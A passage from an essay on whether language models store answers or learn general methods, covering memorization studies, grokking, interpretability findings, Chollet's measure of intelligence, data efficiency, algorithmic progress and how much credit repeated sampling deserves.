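Most of what the models copied without a prompt was text that occurs many times in the training data, such as software licenses and code. The low rates for everyday sentences count against the idea that models mainly paste together long passages. However, the search can't detect paraphrases, so it would miss stored answers that a model had reworded. Barmina and colleagues also tested only models without the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

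Their preparations show how hard it is to find an input that a model hasn't seen. They started with 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers and removed any that appeared in the model's training text. For the model with the most training text, about six trillion tokens, they removed 826. Some of these may have matched because the training text included copies of the volunteers' collection, but a test made of short, ordinary remarks will often repeat something from the training text.

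A model can produce an exact match without having stored the text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers a sum it has not seen before. In their experiments with large training sets without duplicates, models completed training passages hardly more often than new ones, so general knowledge of English could explain nearly all the matches.

### From stored answers to a rule

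*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, describes the clearest case of a network that goes from storing answers to following a rule. They trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

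Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network added. It turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

It then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets how far each step of one hour turns the angle. The right answer scores highest, but with a single value of w, some wrong answers score almost as high. The network therefore adds up the scores from five values of w, because only the right answer gets the top score for all five. The network did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five components, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others.

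The network developed the rule gradually while it still relied on stored answers. Scores on new pairs jumped only later, as the stored answers faded. They faded because training included weight decay, a steady pressure that shrinks the parameters. Without such pressure, the network never switched to the rule. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such features emerge from random starting values.

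The network switched because training penalized large parameters, which is a kind of penalty on resource use. It had not run out of room. All 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits, and the design that Nanda and colleagues describe has roughly 227,000 parameters, enough for about 800,000 bits at 3.6 bits each.

With ordinary text, however, Morris and colleagues found that their models stored details of individual passages until they were full, and began to do better on new text only when the training set exceeded their capacity. This may be because a full model has to use the same parameters for many passages, which forces it to learn what the passages have in common.

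Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, show that a full memory isn't always necessary. They trained small models of different sizes on division with the same kind of clock arithmetic. Some had more than enough room to store every answer but learned the rule without memorizing first. Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how long each model took to learn the rule, and how long it took to memorize random answers with the same number of bits. The time for memorizing was about

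12 × e^(11f) passes through the data

where f is the share of the model's capacity that the answers take up. If they take up half, memorizing takes about 3,100 passes, but if they take up a tenth, it takes only about 37. Larger models therefore tend to memorize first, because the same answers fill less of their capacity. We can't tell from a model's size alone whether it has stored its answers.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) presents the addition network as an example of how researchers can discover the algorithm a network has learned. The network shows that ordinary training can replace a table with a rule. But it is tiny and was trained on the same set of sums thousands of times, so we can't infer from it how a chatbot answers a question about history.

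### Stored facts inside longer calculations

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced some of the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, activity representing Texas appeared inside the model and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A table that paired the whole question with "Austin" would have no Texas step to replace. The model had stored the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but it combined them to answer the question.

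The same model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One roughly estimated the sum. The other used the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. There are only 100 pairs of last digits but 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so a small table inside a general method can help with many sums that may never have appeared in the model's training data. The researchers said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples don't show how often models work this way.

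People also use stored answers in general methods. Choi gives the example of a child who memorizes that 3 × 4 is 12 and later uses the multiplication table to work out 743 × 862 on paper. The memorized table takes up extra space, which lowers the child's intelligence density, but it makes the calculation much faster. Finding stored facts in a model is therefore no reason to think it lacks a general method.

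### Altered and unseen problems

If a model has memorized the answer to a problem, a small change to the problem should lower its score. In 2024 researchers at Apple tested this with grade-school math problems. In one, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't change the total of 190. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Such irrelevant remarks lowered scores by up to 65%. The mistake looks like the result of a shallow pattern, treating a number in the last sentence as something to subtract, rather than a stored answer, because a model that repeated the original answer would have been right.

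Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization ≠ Understanding*, trained ten models on ten descriptions of each of 500 invented facts. In one, the film director Paxton presents a new movie concept to the producer Helen and the actor Blake. The models could complete 76 to 87% of the training sentences exactly. But when a question described the same event and left one role blank, such as the director, they gave exactly the right answer only 10 to 24% of the time. Also training the models on some of these questions raised their accuracy on the rest to between 16 and 31%.

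Ma and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on superficial memorization. That fairly describes what these models did with these facts, but the test is harder than it looks because it reverses the order in which the models learned the facts. In training, they saw the words "Film director Paxton presented" and learned to supply the rest. The question gives the rest and asks for Paxton. Language models often fail at this kind of reversed recall, and people who know a poem by heart can have similar trouble naming the line before a given one. All ten models also dated from 2024 and were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

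Problems that nobody had solved before are a better test of current models, because no text can contain the answer. One example is Anthropic's new algorithm for 3-SAT. One of the company's models found the core of the algorithm by itself. Even if the model only combined known techniques, a table of those techniques wouldn't contain the combination. We can't infer from this discovery how the model answers easier questions, many of which have answers in its training text.

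### Do language models represent anything?

Yetman argues that the behavior of language models depends partly on representations and isn't just table lookup. On this account, an internal state represents something, such as the color of a square on a board, if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it makes the system's behavior reliable as circumstances change, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behavior. A lookup table can only return what somebody stored in it, so Yetman looks for cases where a model handles something new.

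Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. To test for memorization, they trained it again without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on games that began with any of the four moves.

This is strong evidence against a table of move sequences but weaker evidence about unfamiliar boards, because different openings can lead to the same position. If White plays C3 in between, Black can play D3 and C4 in either order and reach the same board. However, only a network that keeps track of the board could take advantage of this. Li and colleagues trained a separate program to read each square's color from the network's internal activity, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that it was wrong only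 1.7% of the time. When Li's team changed the activity that represented a square, the network changed its moves to fit the altered board.

Yetman also discusses GPT-3, a general language model. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave it 60 examples of color names with their numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole color space, so that every name had an unfamiliar code but similar colors still had similar codes. GPT-3 scored 36%. When they shuffled the codes at random, it scored 13%. These scores are modest, but a table of memorized codes can't explain why GPT-3 did as well with the rotated codes as with the real ones.

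Yetman also considers a fuzzy lookup table, which groups similar inputs. A translation program might store "kitten" by its pairs of neighboring letters, along with the French word *chaton*. Given the new word "kitty", it would find that three of the letter pairs match and return *chaton* again. Yetman replies that such groups are themselves representations of the input, so the fuzzy table is not an alternative to the representational view. This reply succeeds, but it makes the view less impressive, because a system can have representations in Yetman's sense and still rely on shallow patterns. For example, "kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten", so the program would translate it as *chaton* too.

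Yetman gives a similar reply to the writer Ted Chiang, who in 2023 compared language models to a blurry JPEG of the web. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, and compression may be how a model forms its representations. Chiang also wrote that nobody would ever find an exact quotation in such a model, but Cooper and colleagues have since shown that language models can reproduce text from a few books word for word.

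Goldstein and Levinstein say that whether memorization matters depends on what representation requires. If a state only has to carry information, memorized text qualifies. If representation requires reasoning about the world, memorization could rule it out. They reply that models generalize well beyond their training data. Their main examples are the addition network and Othello-GPT, which show that a network needn't be a table, but each learned a single narrow task. The color test and the Dallas example are better evidence about general language models.

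Success on new problems isn't enough to show how a system works. Yetman imagines a driver called Maha collecting her children from school by an unfamiliar route. If she arrives, she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a rule such as always turning right. In 2024 the philosopher Alex Grzankowski made a similar point about Microsoft researchers who had judged GPT-4's intelligence by its answers. He argued that how a system produces its answers matters, so we should study its insides, which turns Block's psychologism into a research program. In the first part of their introduction, Millière and Buckner warn against the opposite error, the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a model lacks an ability just because we can describe its workings in simple terms, such as predicting the next word. "Compressed lookup table" can be such a description, which leaves open whether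 the model adds by remembering sums or by combining angles.

### Judging a single answer

The lookup-table objection is still useful when it concerns a particular answer. If the solution to a famous puzzle appears in a model's training text, and the model solves that puzzle but fails when we change the numbers, its success is poor evidence that it can solve such puzzles. When a model recites *Harry Potter*, the wit is J. K. Rowling's, just as the brilliant moves that Jones copied in Block's chess story belonged to the grandmasters.

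But Jones was still intelligent in Block's sense, and a model that recites one answer may work out another. Block could call his machine unintelligent because every reply it gave came from a tape, whereas a language model can store only a tiny fraction of the replies it might need. Extending his verdict to a whole model would require showing that the answers it doesn't store come from equally mindless methods.

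A correct answer to an unfamiliar problem is also limited evidence. There are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a trillion-parameter model that stored nothing but their products could hold about 27 billion of them. If we pick a pair at random, the chance that its product is stored is about one in 3 × 10^29. A model that gets the product right has almost certainly calculated it, but the same model may still answer a riddle from memory.

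## Does training on vast data buy skill without intelligence?

A language model that correctly multiplies two 20-digit numbers has almost certainly calculated the answer, but it may have needed far more worked examples than a child does to learn how. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives an influential definition of intelligence that treats this difference as more important than the skill itself. Under this definition, a system's intelligence is how efficiently it learns new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the tests differ from what it practiced on.

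### Buying skill

Chollet imagines an engineer who writes a chatbot by listing an answer to each possible query. Like Block, he says that the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. The program records the engineer's answers, as paper records a proof, and has no intelligence of its own.

Developers can get the same result by supplying data. Chollet's example is a hashtable (a kind of lookup table) that stores game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it returns the move stored for the most similar old one. With enough examples, it could master any video game. But its ability to handle unfamiliar situations depends only on how it judges similarity, and more data never improves that judgment. So developers with unlimited training data, or unlimited built-in knowledge, can "buy" as much skill as they like.

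OpenAI's program Five practiced the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Chollet points out that it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and that ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

When each lock's setting is its label written backward, a machine that only stores settings needs all 1,048,576 examples to open every lock, but a person who notices the pattern after three examples ends up with the same skill.

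In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers) were conceptually similar to his hashtable. That description no longer fits the best systems. It is hard to see which stored neighbor could have supplied the core of Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT. But he is still right that a system's skill doesn't show how well it learns if we don't know how much data it used.

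### Chollet's formula

Chollet distinguishes a learning system from the program it produces. During training, the system receives situations, responds to them and gets feedback. It then produces a "skill program", a fixed procedure for the task, and the test applies this program to new situations. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it.

In simplified form, the formula is

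intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Chollet treats the value of a task, meaning the importance we attach to it, as a subjective choice. The full formula also lowers the score of a system that reaches the required skill only some of the time. Generalization difficulty, priors and experience are all measured as fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

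Priors are the share of that program that the system's initial state supplies. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives, summed over the steps of its training. Irrelevant data and repetition of what the system has already learned add nothing. But information that the system fails to learn counts again each time it appears.

Generalization difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond the training. Suppose we have the system's initial state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the shortest good program for the test that we would still be missing.

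As an example, take a task whose shortest good program is 100 bits long, and set value and skill to one.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learns each lesson the first time | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Needs each lesson five times | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 | about 0.1 |
| Starts with 90 of the 100 bits | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |
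| Trains on every test case | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Building in 90 bits lowers the score by leaving at most ten bits for generalization. The sum of priors and experience stays the same, because the system has 90 fewer bits to learn. Training on every test case leaves no bits for generalization, because whatever works in training also works in the test.

Oddly, this measure gives the locks with backward labels a generalization difficulty of zero, because the shortest program that opens the training locks, "reverse the label", also opens all the others. The person who spotted the pattern therefore gets no credit. Chollet accepts the general point and says that intelligence isn't a matter of fitting the simplest program to the data. In his example, a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simple rule "positive numbers are true" fails on −0.1, which is also "true", whereas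 a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

His example shows that the simplest rule can fail. But scientists often spend years looking for the simplest rule that fits their data, and it seems wrong to give them no credit because the rule keeps working. Like other measures based on shortest programs, the formula also usually can't be calculated exactly. Chollet offers the definition as a useful guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

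### How the formula treats the three cases

Block's table scores zero because it contains every reply from the start and learns nothing. The score doesn't depend on the price of memory or on who filled the table, so it would still be zero if memory were nearly free or the table had come about by accident. Definitions that count storage or construction work had trouble with those cases.

The same reasoning seems unfair to people who can no longer learn. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison couldn't form lasting memories of new facts or events, yet he still scored above average on IQ tests. Chollet could reply that Molaison still learned within each task, for as long as he could keep it in mind.

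Exhaustive search gets a more complicated verdict. On the 20-bit lock with a display, one reading gives someone who knows nothing about the setting about three bits of information. The tester remembers the readings, so 20 bits of experience are enough. The motor ignores them, so each reading is new to it, and by the time it opens the lock it has received roughly 1.6 million bits of information about a 20-bit setting. Without a display, a failed trial gives almost no information, so the motor has little to waste. The denominator of Chollet's formula therefore penalizes the motor only where a better method exists. (Strictly, neither searcher earns a positive score for opening a single lock, because the setting that works in training also works in the test.)

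However, the formula leaves out computing time. Levin's search might run every possible program for 40 million years to find a method that a person finds in a minute. If both used the same examples and started with the same knowledge, they would get the same score. Chollet says one could add terms for computing, time, energy and risk. Without them, his definition penalizes brute force only when it wastes information.

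Chollet gives natural selection some credit. He writes that human bodies evolved for running on the East African savanna but can also climb Mount Everest and play basketball, so selection's products can handle tasks that played no part in their evolution. He thinks the only reason we don't call evolution intelligent is that it isn't humanlike enough. But he also describes it as an extremely low-bandwidth way of getting information into genes. Foxes catch slow rabbits in every generation, and each time the rabbits' genes change only slightly. The formula counts all those generations of catches as experience, so natural selection scores low.

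### How much do people and models read?

A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day has encountered about 220 million words by age 20, or roughly 285 million tokens. Developers rarely publish how much text they train their best models on. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, mention in passing hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the last row below uses 200 trillion.

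| Learner | Tokens | Time needed at the person's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person aged 20 | 285 million | 20 years |
| Model trained on OpenWebText, a 2019 collection | 9 billion | about 630 years |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, mentioned by Morris and colleagues | 15 trillion | about 1 million years |
| Current frontier model | 200 trillion | about 14 million years |

The frontier model in the last row uses about 700,000 times as much text as the person. Patel and Han explain that developers choose to train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as would make the best use of their training compute, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Even if we divide the ratio by 100 to account for this, the model uses 7,000 times as much text as the person.

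Models also learn more subjects and languages than any one person. Chollet therefore recommends comparing two systems only on tasks that both can learn, and at the same level of skill. Nobody has measured how much this reduces the gap between models and people.

Another objection is that people learn from much more than text. A human eye sends the brain about ten million bits per second, or about 4 × 10^15 bits by the age of 20. At four bits per token, 200 trillion tokens contain only 8 × 10^14 bits. But most of the eye's signal barely changes from one moment to the next, and Chollet's formula counts only information that is new and relevant to the task. People born blind also learn to talk and reason without visual input, so vision can't explain most of the difference.

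### Is training more like childhood or evolution?

These comparisons equate a model's training with a person's childhood. But a model starts training with random parameters, whereas Chollet cites evidence that babies are born with some grasp of objects, other agents, small numbers and space. Perhaps training has to supply both what evolution gives babies and what children learn.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having two levels of optimization. A slow outer process depends on what ultimately matters, such as survival or bankruptcy. This process shapes a faster inner one, which learns from more frequent signals but may pursue the wrong thing. A company that learned only from whether it went bankrupt would get one bit of feedback on billions of decisions, so its managers rely on sales figures and plans instead. Similarly, evolution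 shapes brains, which learn much faster than evolution does.

Developers can train a neural network to fill the role of the brain. Branwen gives the example of a maze whose reward switches between the left and right arms from time to time. By practicing on many such mazes, a network can learn to count its recent failures and change sides after a few. It then adapts to each new maze without further changes to its parameters. The essay calls this amortized optimization, because developers spread the work of learning a method over many training episodes. The network has learned a way of adapting rather than the answer to each maze.

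Language models also adapt to their prompts. GPT-3 used 60 examples of colors and their codes to name other colors, without any change to its parameters. If training corresponds to evolution and reading the prompt corresponds to a lifetime, then GPT-3's experience of that task was 60 examples, not the billions of tokens in its training text. It is somewhat like Molaison, because it can use what it has just read but keeps none of it when the conversation ends.

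Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives reasons to distrust this comparison. He argues against a forecast that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did, while the methods for keeping them safe fail. In his view, humans advanced suddenly because of a peculiar bottleneck in evolution. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. In most animals, what those updates achieved is lost at death, and only a slight change in the population's genes remains. Human culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

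AI developers put most of a training budget into one large model and keep the result, instead of training millions of small models and deleting what each one learned. Pope notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute.

The training method also differs from natural selection, which acts on the success of whole organisms. Standard training works out how each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts that parameter accordingly. Branwen cites an experiment on Atari games in which methods that made only crude use of this information needed a third to a tenth as many games as an evolutionary method.

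Pope's argument is a convincing reason not to predict AI progress from human prehistory, but it doesn't show that training is the same as childhood. Training gives a model facts that a child learns at school, such as the capital of Texas, but also general ways of using new examples, some of which people may get from evolution. The model learns both from the same text, so we can't neatly divide its training between them.

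### If models pay for training, should people pay for evolution?

A defender of language models can call it a double standard to count trillions of training tokens against a model but not 3.85 billion years of evolution against a person who learns quickly because of an evolved brain. The table shows how counting evolution affects the ranking, with the model trained on 15 trillion tokens as the example.

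| What we count | Person | Model | Who uses less? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text since birth or the start of training | 285 million tokens | 15 trillion tokens | Person, by a factor of about 50,000 |
| The same text in bits, plus the person's whole genome | about 7 billion bits | about 60 trillion bits | Person, by a factor of about 8,000 |
| Trials, including evolution for the person only | perhaps 6.5 × 10^39 cells | 15 trillion predictions | Model, by a factor of about 4 × 10^26 |
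| Trials, including evolution for both | perhaps 6.5 × 10^39 | very slightly more | Nearly equal |
| Examples of a new task | often a few | often a few | Depends on the task |

Counting evolution as part of a person's training but not the model's is hard to defend. People with evolved brains designed the model and wrote its training text. If the evolution of those brains counts towards the training behind a person's skill, it also counts towards the training behind the model's. Evolution then makes up most of both totals, and we can no longer use the comparison to distinguish fast learners from slow ones.

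Chollet's way of counting is closest to the genome row, because he measures how much information a system starts with, not how long it took to acquire. The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, which can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, however many organisms died to produce it. Most of the genome has nothing to do with learning, so counting all of it favors the model. Even so, the person uses far less information than the model. This largely answers the charge of a double standard if the resource is information, but the charge is fair if the resource is trials.

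Chollet complicates this by counting inborn knowledge about objects or numbers as a prior, but not inborn strategies for learning, because those strategies "*are* intelligence". To be consistent, we should also exclude whatever a language model has learned about how to learn, and count only its knowledge of particular subjects. Nobody knows how to separate the two in a trained model. Chollet admits the boundary is blurred in people too, since knowing more makes it easier to learn.

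The number of new examples a finished model needs is the most useful figure for predicting how it will handle an unfamiliar task. But it doesn't show whether the model learned efficiently during training. A company would also need to know that when deciding whether to train another model on a subject with few written sources.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* seems to count against caring about efficiency at all. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued that general methods that can use more computing work best in the long run. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built human knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, until search and learning on faster computers did better.

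Sutton's lesson conflicts with Chollet's advice that developers should build core human knowledge, such as the idea of an object, into general AI systems. Language models have so far supported Sutton, because they became good at a huge range of tasks without anyone building such concepts into them.

But Sutton doesn't show that only the amount of computing matters. He favors search and learning because their results keep improving as the computing budget grows. The motor can also use any amount of computing, but doubling its trials lets it open a lock with just one more switch. Methods therefore differ in how well they use large budgets, which is what Hanson wanted a production function to show. Built-in knowledge may be more efficient with a small computer but less efficient with a large one.

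### What has improved at fixed resources?

AI systems can improve because developers use more resources or because they get more out of the same resources. We can measure the second kind of progress by how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated gains of about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 36 units of computing now would take one unit in two years. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method puts the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale, so it can compare models that didn't all take the same tests.

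Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, similarly said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more computing, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, so these far more capable models used at most about five times as much computing. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cautions that the strongest Claude models could have used more, since the figure covers only most of the year's models.

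The evidence from OpenAI is more striking but harder to interpret. The company published figures for how well 13 of its models, before any further training, predict a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year.

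This curve shows prediction error against time, not against resources. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger models, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and scaled up. If so, the sudden drop reflects both better methods and more computing. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, though the blog's author doubts this.

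Prediction error also doesn't measure what models learn later in training, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Their prediction errors were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which also takes computing, so the higher score isn't purely a gain in efficiency.

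Patel and Han come closest to a controlled experiment. They combined each year's best public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's best public text collections, and trained small models with the same amount of computing. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which is slightly less than doubling every year.

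That is far below sixfold a year, and scale may be part of the reason. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, ten million times fewer than 10^26. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one method saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. The size of "gains at fixed resources" therefore depends on the level at which we fix the resources.

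Better text accounts for a large share of the improvement, and much of that share came from people and programs that selected the most useful pages. This is also a problem for Chollet, who accepts that a better curriculum raises the intelligence a system shows. An unchanged learner could therefore score higher because somebody else chose its training text.

Finding better algorithms takes resources as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

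(research labor)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

Doubling the computing for experiments then speeds up progress by about 37%, even if the number of researchers stays the same. Those experiments help build a model, but its own training figures don't include the computing they use. As with the lock table, reuse reduces the amount per use, because developers can use a better algorithm in every later model.

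Even a steady sixfold gain in computing efficiency wouldn't show that models are becoming more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because his definition counts information rather than computing. A method can save computing while using more data, and text collections have grown more than a thousandfold since 2019. Other methods save data but need more computing. Branwen describes PILCO, a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as ten attempts, where common methods can struggle to do so in 10,000. PILCO builds a model of the cart and plans with it, which takes so much computing that nobody can use it on much harder problems.

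Researchers have to limit training data to find out whether models are learning more from each example. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, allows at most 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. The first winner scored higher overall on the contest's language tests than a model trained on trillions of words, but it went through its small dataset hundreds of times.

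## When a model samples and searches at length, is that brute force?

Developers can use computing power to answer a single question as well as to train a model. They can let a trained model work on the question for hours, or have it try thousands of times and keep the attempt that succeeds. This closely resembles the motor that steps through a lock's settings only if each attempt has almost no chance of success.

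### Ways to spend computing on one problem

The most common way for a model to search at length is long reasoning, in which it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It can try an approach, find a mistake and try something else. It reads everything it has written so far, so a failed approach can affect what it tries next.

Developers can also draw many samples. A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers, and developers need a way to choose among them. For some problems a computer can check each answer reliably, by running a program against tests or by verifying a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Without such a checker, developers often take the most common answer.

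Code evolution adds selection to sampling. A language model writes programs, a computer scores them, and the best ones go back into the prompt with a request for improved versions. The model replaces random mutation.

Developers often combine these methods. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a prompt with instructions for the model to divide its work among up to 64 agents, which ran in parallel and communicated with each other. The instructions also required at least eight hours of work on the problem before the model gave up.

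### Dividing the credit

Suppose a problem calls for an answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and only one answer is acceptable. There are 10^5000 possible answers, so a random guess succeeds with probability 10^−5000, and finding the right answer takes about 16,610 bits of optimization power. If a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 samples, picking out that sample takes about 10 bits, so the search supplies 10 bits and the model supplies the other 16,600.

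More generally, let p be the chance that one of the model's samples is acceptable, and q the chance that a random string is. Then

total bits = log₂(1 ÷ q)

model's share = log₂(p ÷ q)

search's share = log₂(1 ÷ p)

| Chance of success per sample | Samples needed on average | Search's share | Model's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 1 | 0 bits | 16,610 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 bits | 16,600 bits |
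| 1 in a billion | a billion | 30 bits | 16,580 bits |
| 1 in 10^5000 | 10^5000 | 16,610 bits | 0 bits |

Only the last row is pure brute force. Sampling can never supply many bits, because each extra bit requires twice as many samples. If a company used 10^26 operations on one problem, about as many as it takes to train a frontier model, and each sample took 10^15 operations, it could draw 10^11 samples, which would supply about 37 bits.

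But supplying a small share of the bits can take nearly all the computation used to answer. In the second row, the checker rejects 999 samples for each one it accepts, even though the model supplies 99.9% of the bits.

The information a search gains comes from the checker, since the samples alone don't show which answer is right. Suppose a model gets one answer in 1,000 right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. From 1,000 samples, the checker will accept, on average, one right answer and ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer will be right only about 9% of the time.

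### When many answers are acceptable

Most problems have more than one acceptable answer, since a proof can be worded differently and a program can use different variable names. If 10^2000 of the 10^5000 strings are acceptable, the total falls from 16,610 bits to 9,966. The search's share is still 10 bits, because it depends only on how often the model succeeds, so only the model's share falls.

Much of what remains is ordinary fluency. At four bits per token, there are about 2^4,000 plausible English texts of 1,000 tokens. Writing any one of them instead of a random string accounts for about 12,600 bits, even if the text has nothing to do with the problem.

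It may therefore be fairer to compare the model with an imaginary writer who produces fluent text at random. Suppose 2^3,900 of the plausible texts solve the problem. The writer then succeeds once in 2^100 attempts, so by this standard a solution is worth 100 bits. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 samples supplies about 90 of them. The figure 2^3,900 is invented, and nobody knows how to count the acceptable answers to a real research problem.

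Comparing two models doesn't require counting the acceptable answers. If an older model solves a problem once in a million samples and a newer one solves it once in 1,000, the newer model supplies about ten more bits.

### Search that happened during training

A model that has memorized the answer gets credit for all 16,610 bits, for the same reason that the slip of paper scored so well on the lock. The model's share can also include the results of earlier searching. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many problems repeatedly, check the answers, and adjust the parameters to make successful answers more likely. Suppose this raises the model's success rate on one kind of problem from one in a million to one in ten. The search's share drops from about 20 bits to 3, and the model's share rises by 17, although the improvement came from samples drawn during training.

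Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found signs of this in 2025, when they compared language models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many samples. The training had apparently made it easier to find solutions the original models could already reach, rather than adding new ones. Those models were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for systems trained for much longer.

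Bits therefore measure how much searching remains when the model answers, but not how much was done to train it. A full account would have to include the training samples and divide them among all the problems people use the model for, which raises the same difficulty as counting the work of building the lock table.

### Success against number of samples

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem with each sample, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent samples is

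1 − (1 − p)^k

When p is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 1,000 samples and 95% with 3,000. The share of problems solved across a whole set rises more gradually, because p differs from problem to problem. With k samples each, the model solves most of the problems for which p is well above 1/k and few of the rest.

In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues at Stanford University and elsewhere measured how the share of problems a model solves changes with the number of samples, using up to 10,000 per problem. On a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one sample per bug and 56% with 250. The extra samples were useful because tests could identify the working fixes.

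Their results on competition mathematics, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, show what happens without a checker. They compared how often at least one sample was correct with how often standard selection methods, such as taking the most common answer, picked a correct one.

| Samples per problem | At least one correct | Correct answer selected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% |
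| 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% |

With 100 times as many samples, the model almost always produced at least one correct answer, but the selection methods could hardly ever use it.

The middle column can also make a model look better than it is. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random will almost certainly include the right one among 10,000 guesses. A high success rate with many samples is therefore evidence of guidance only if random guessing does much worse with the same number of samples.

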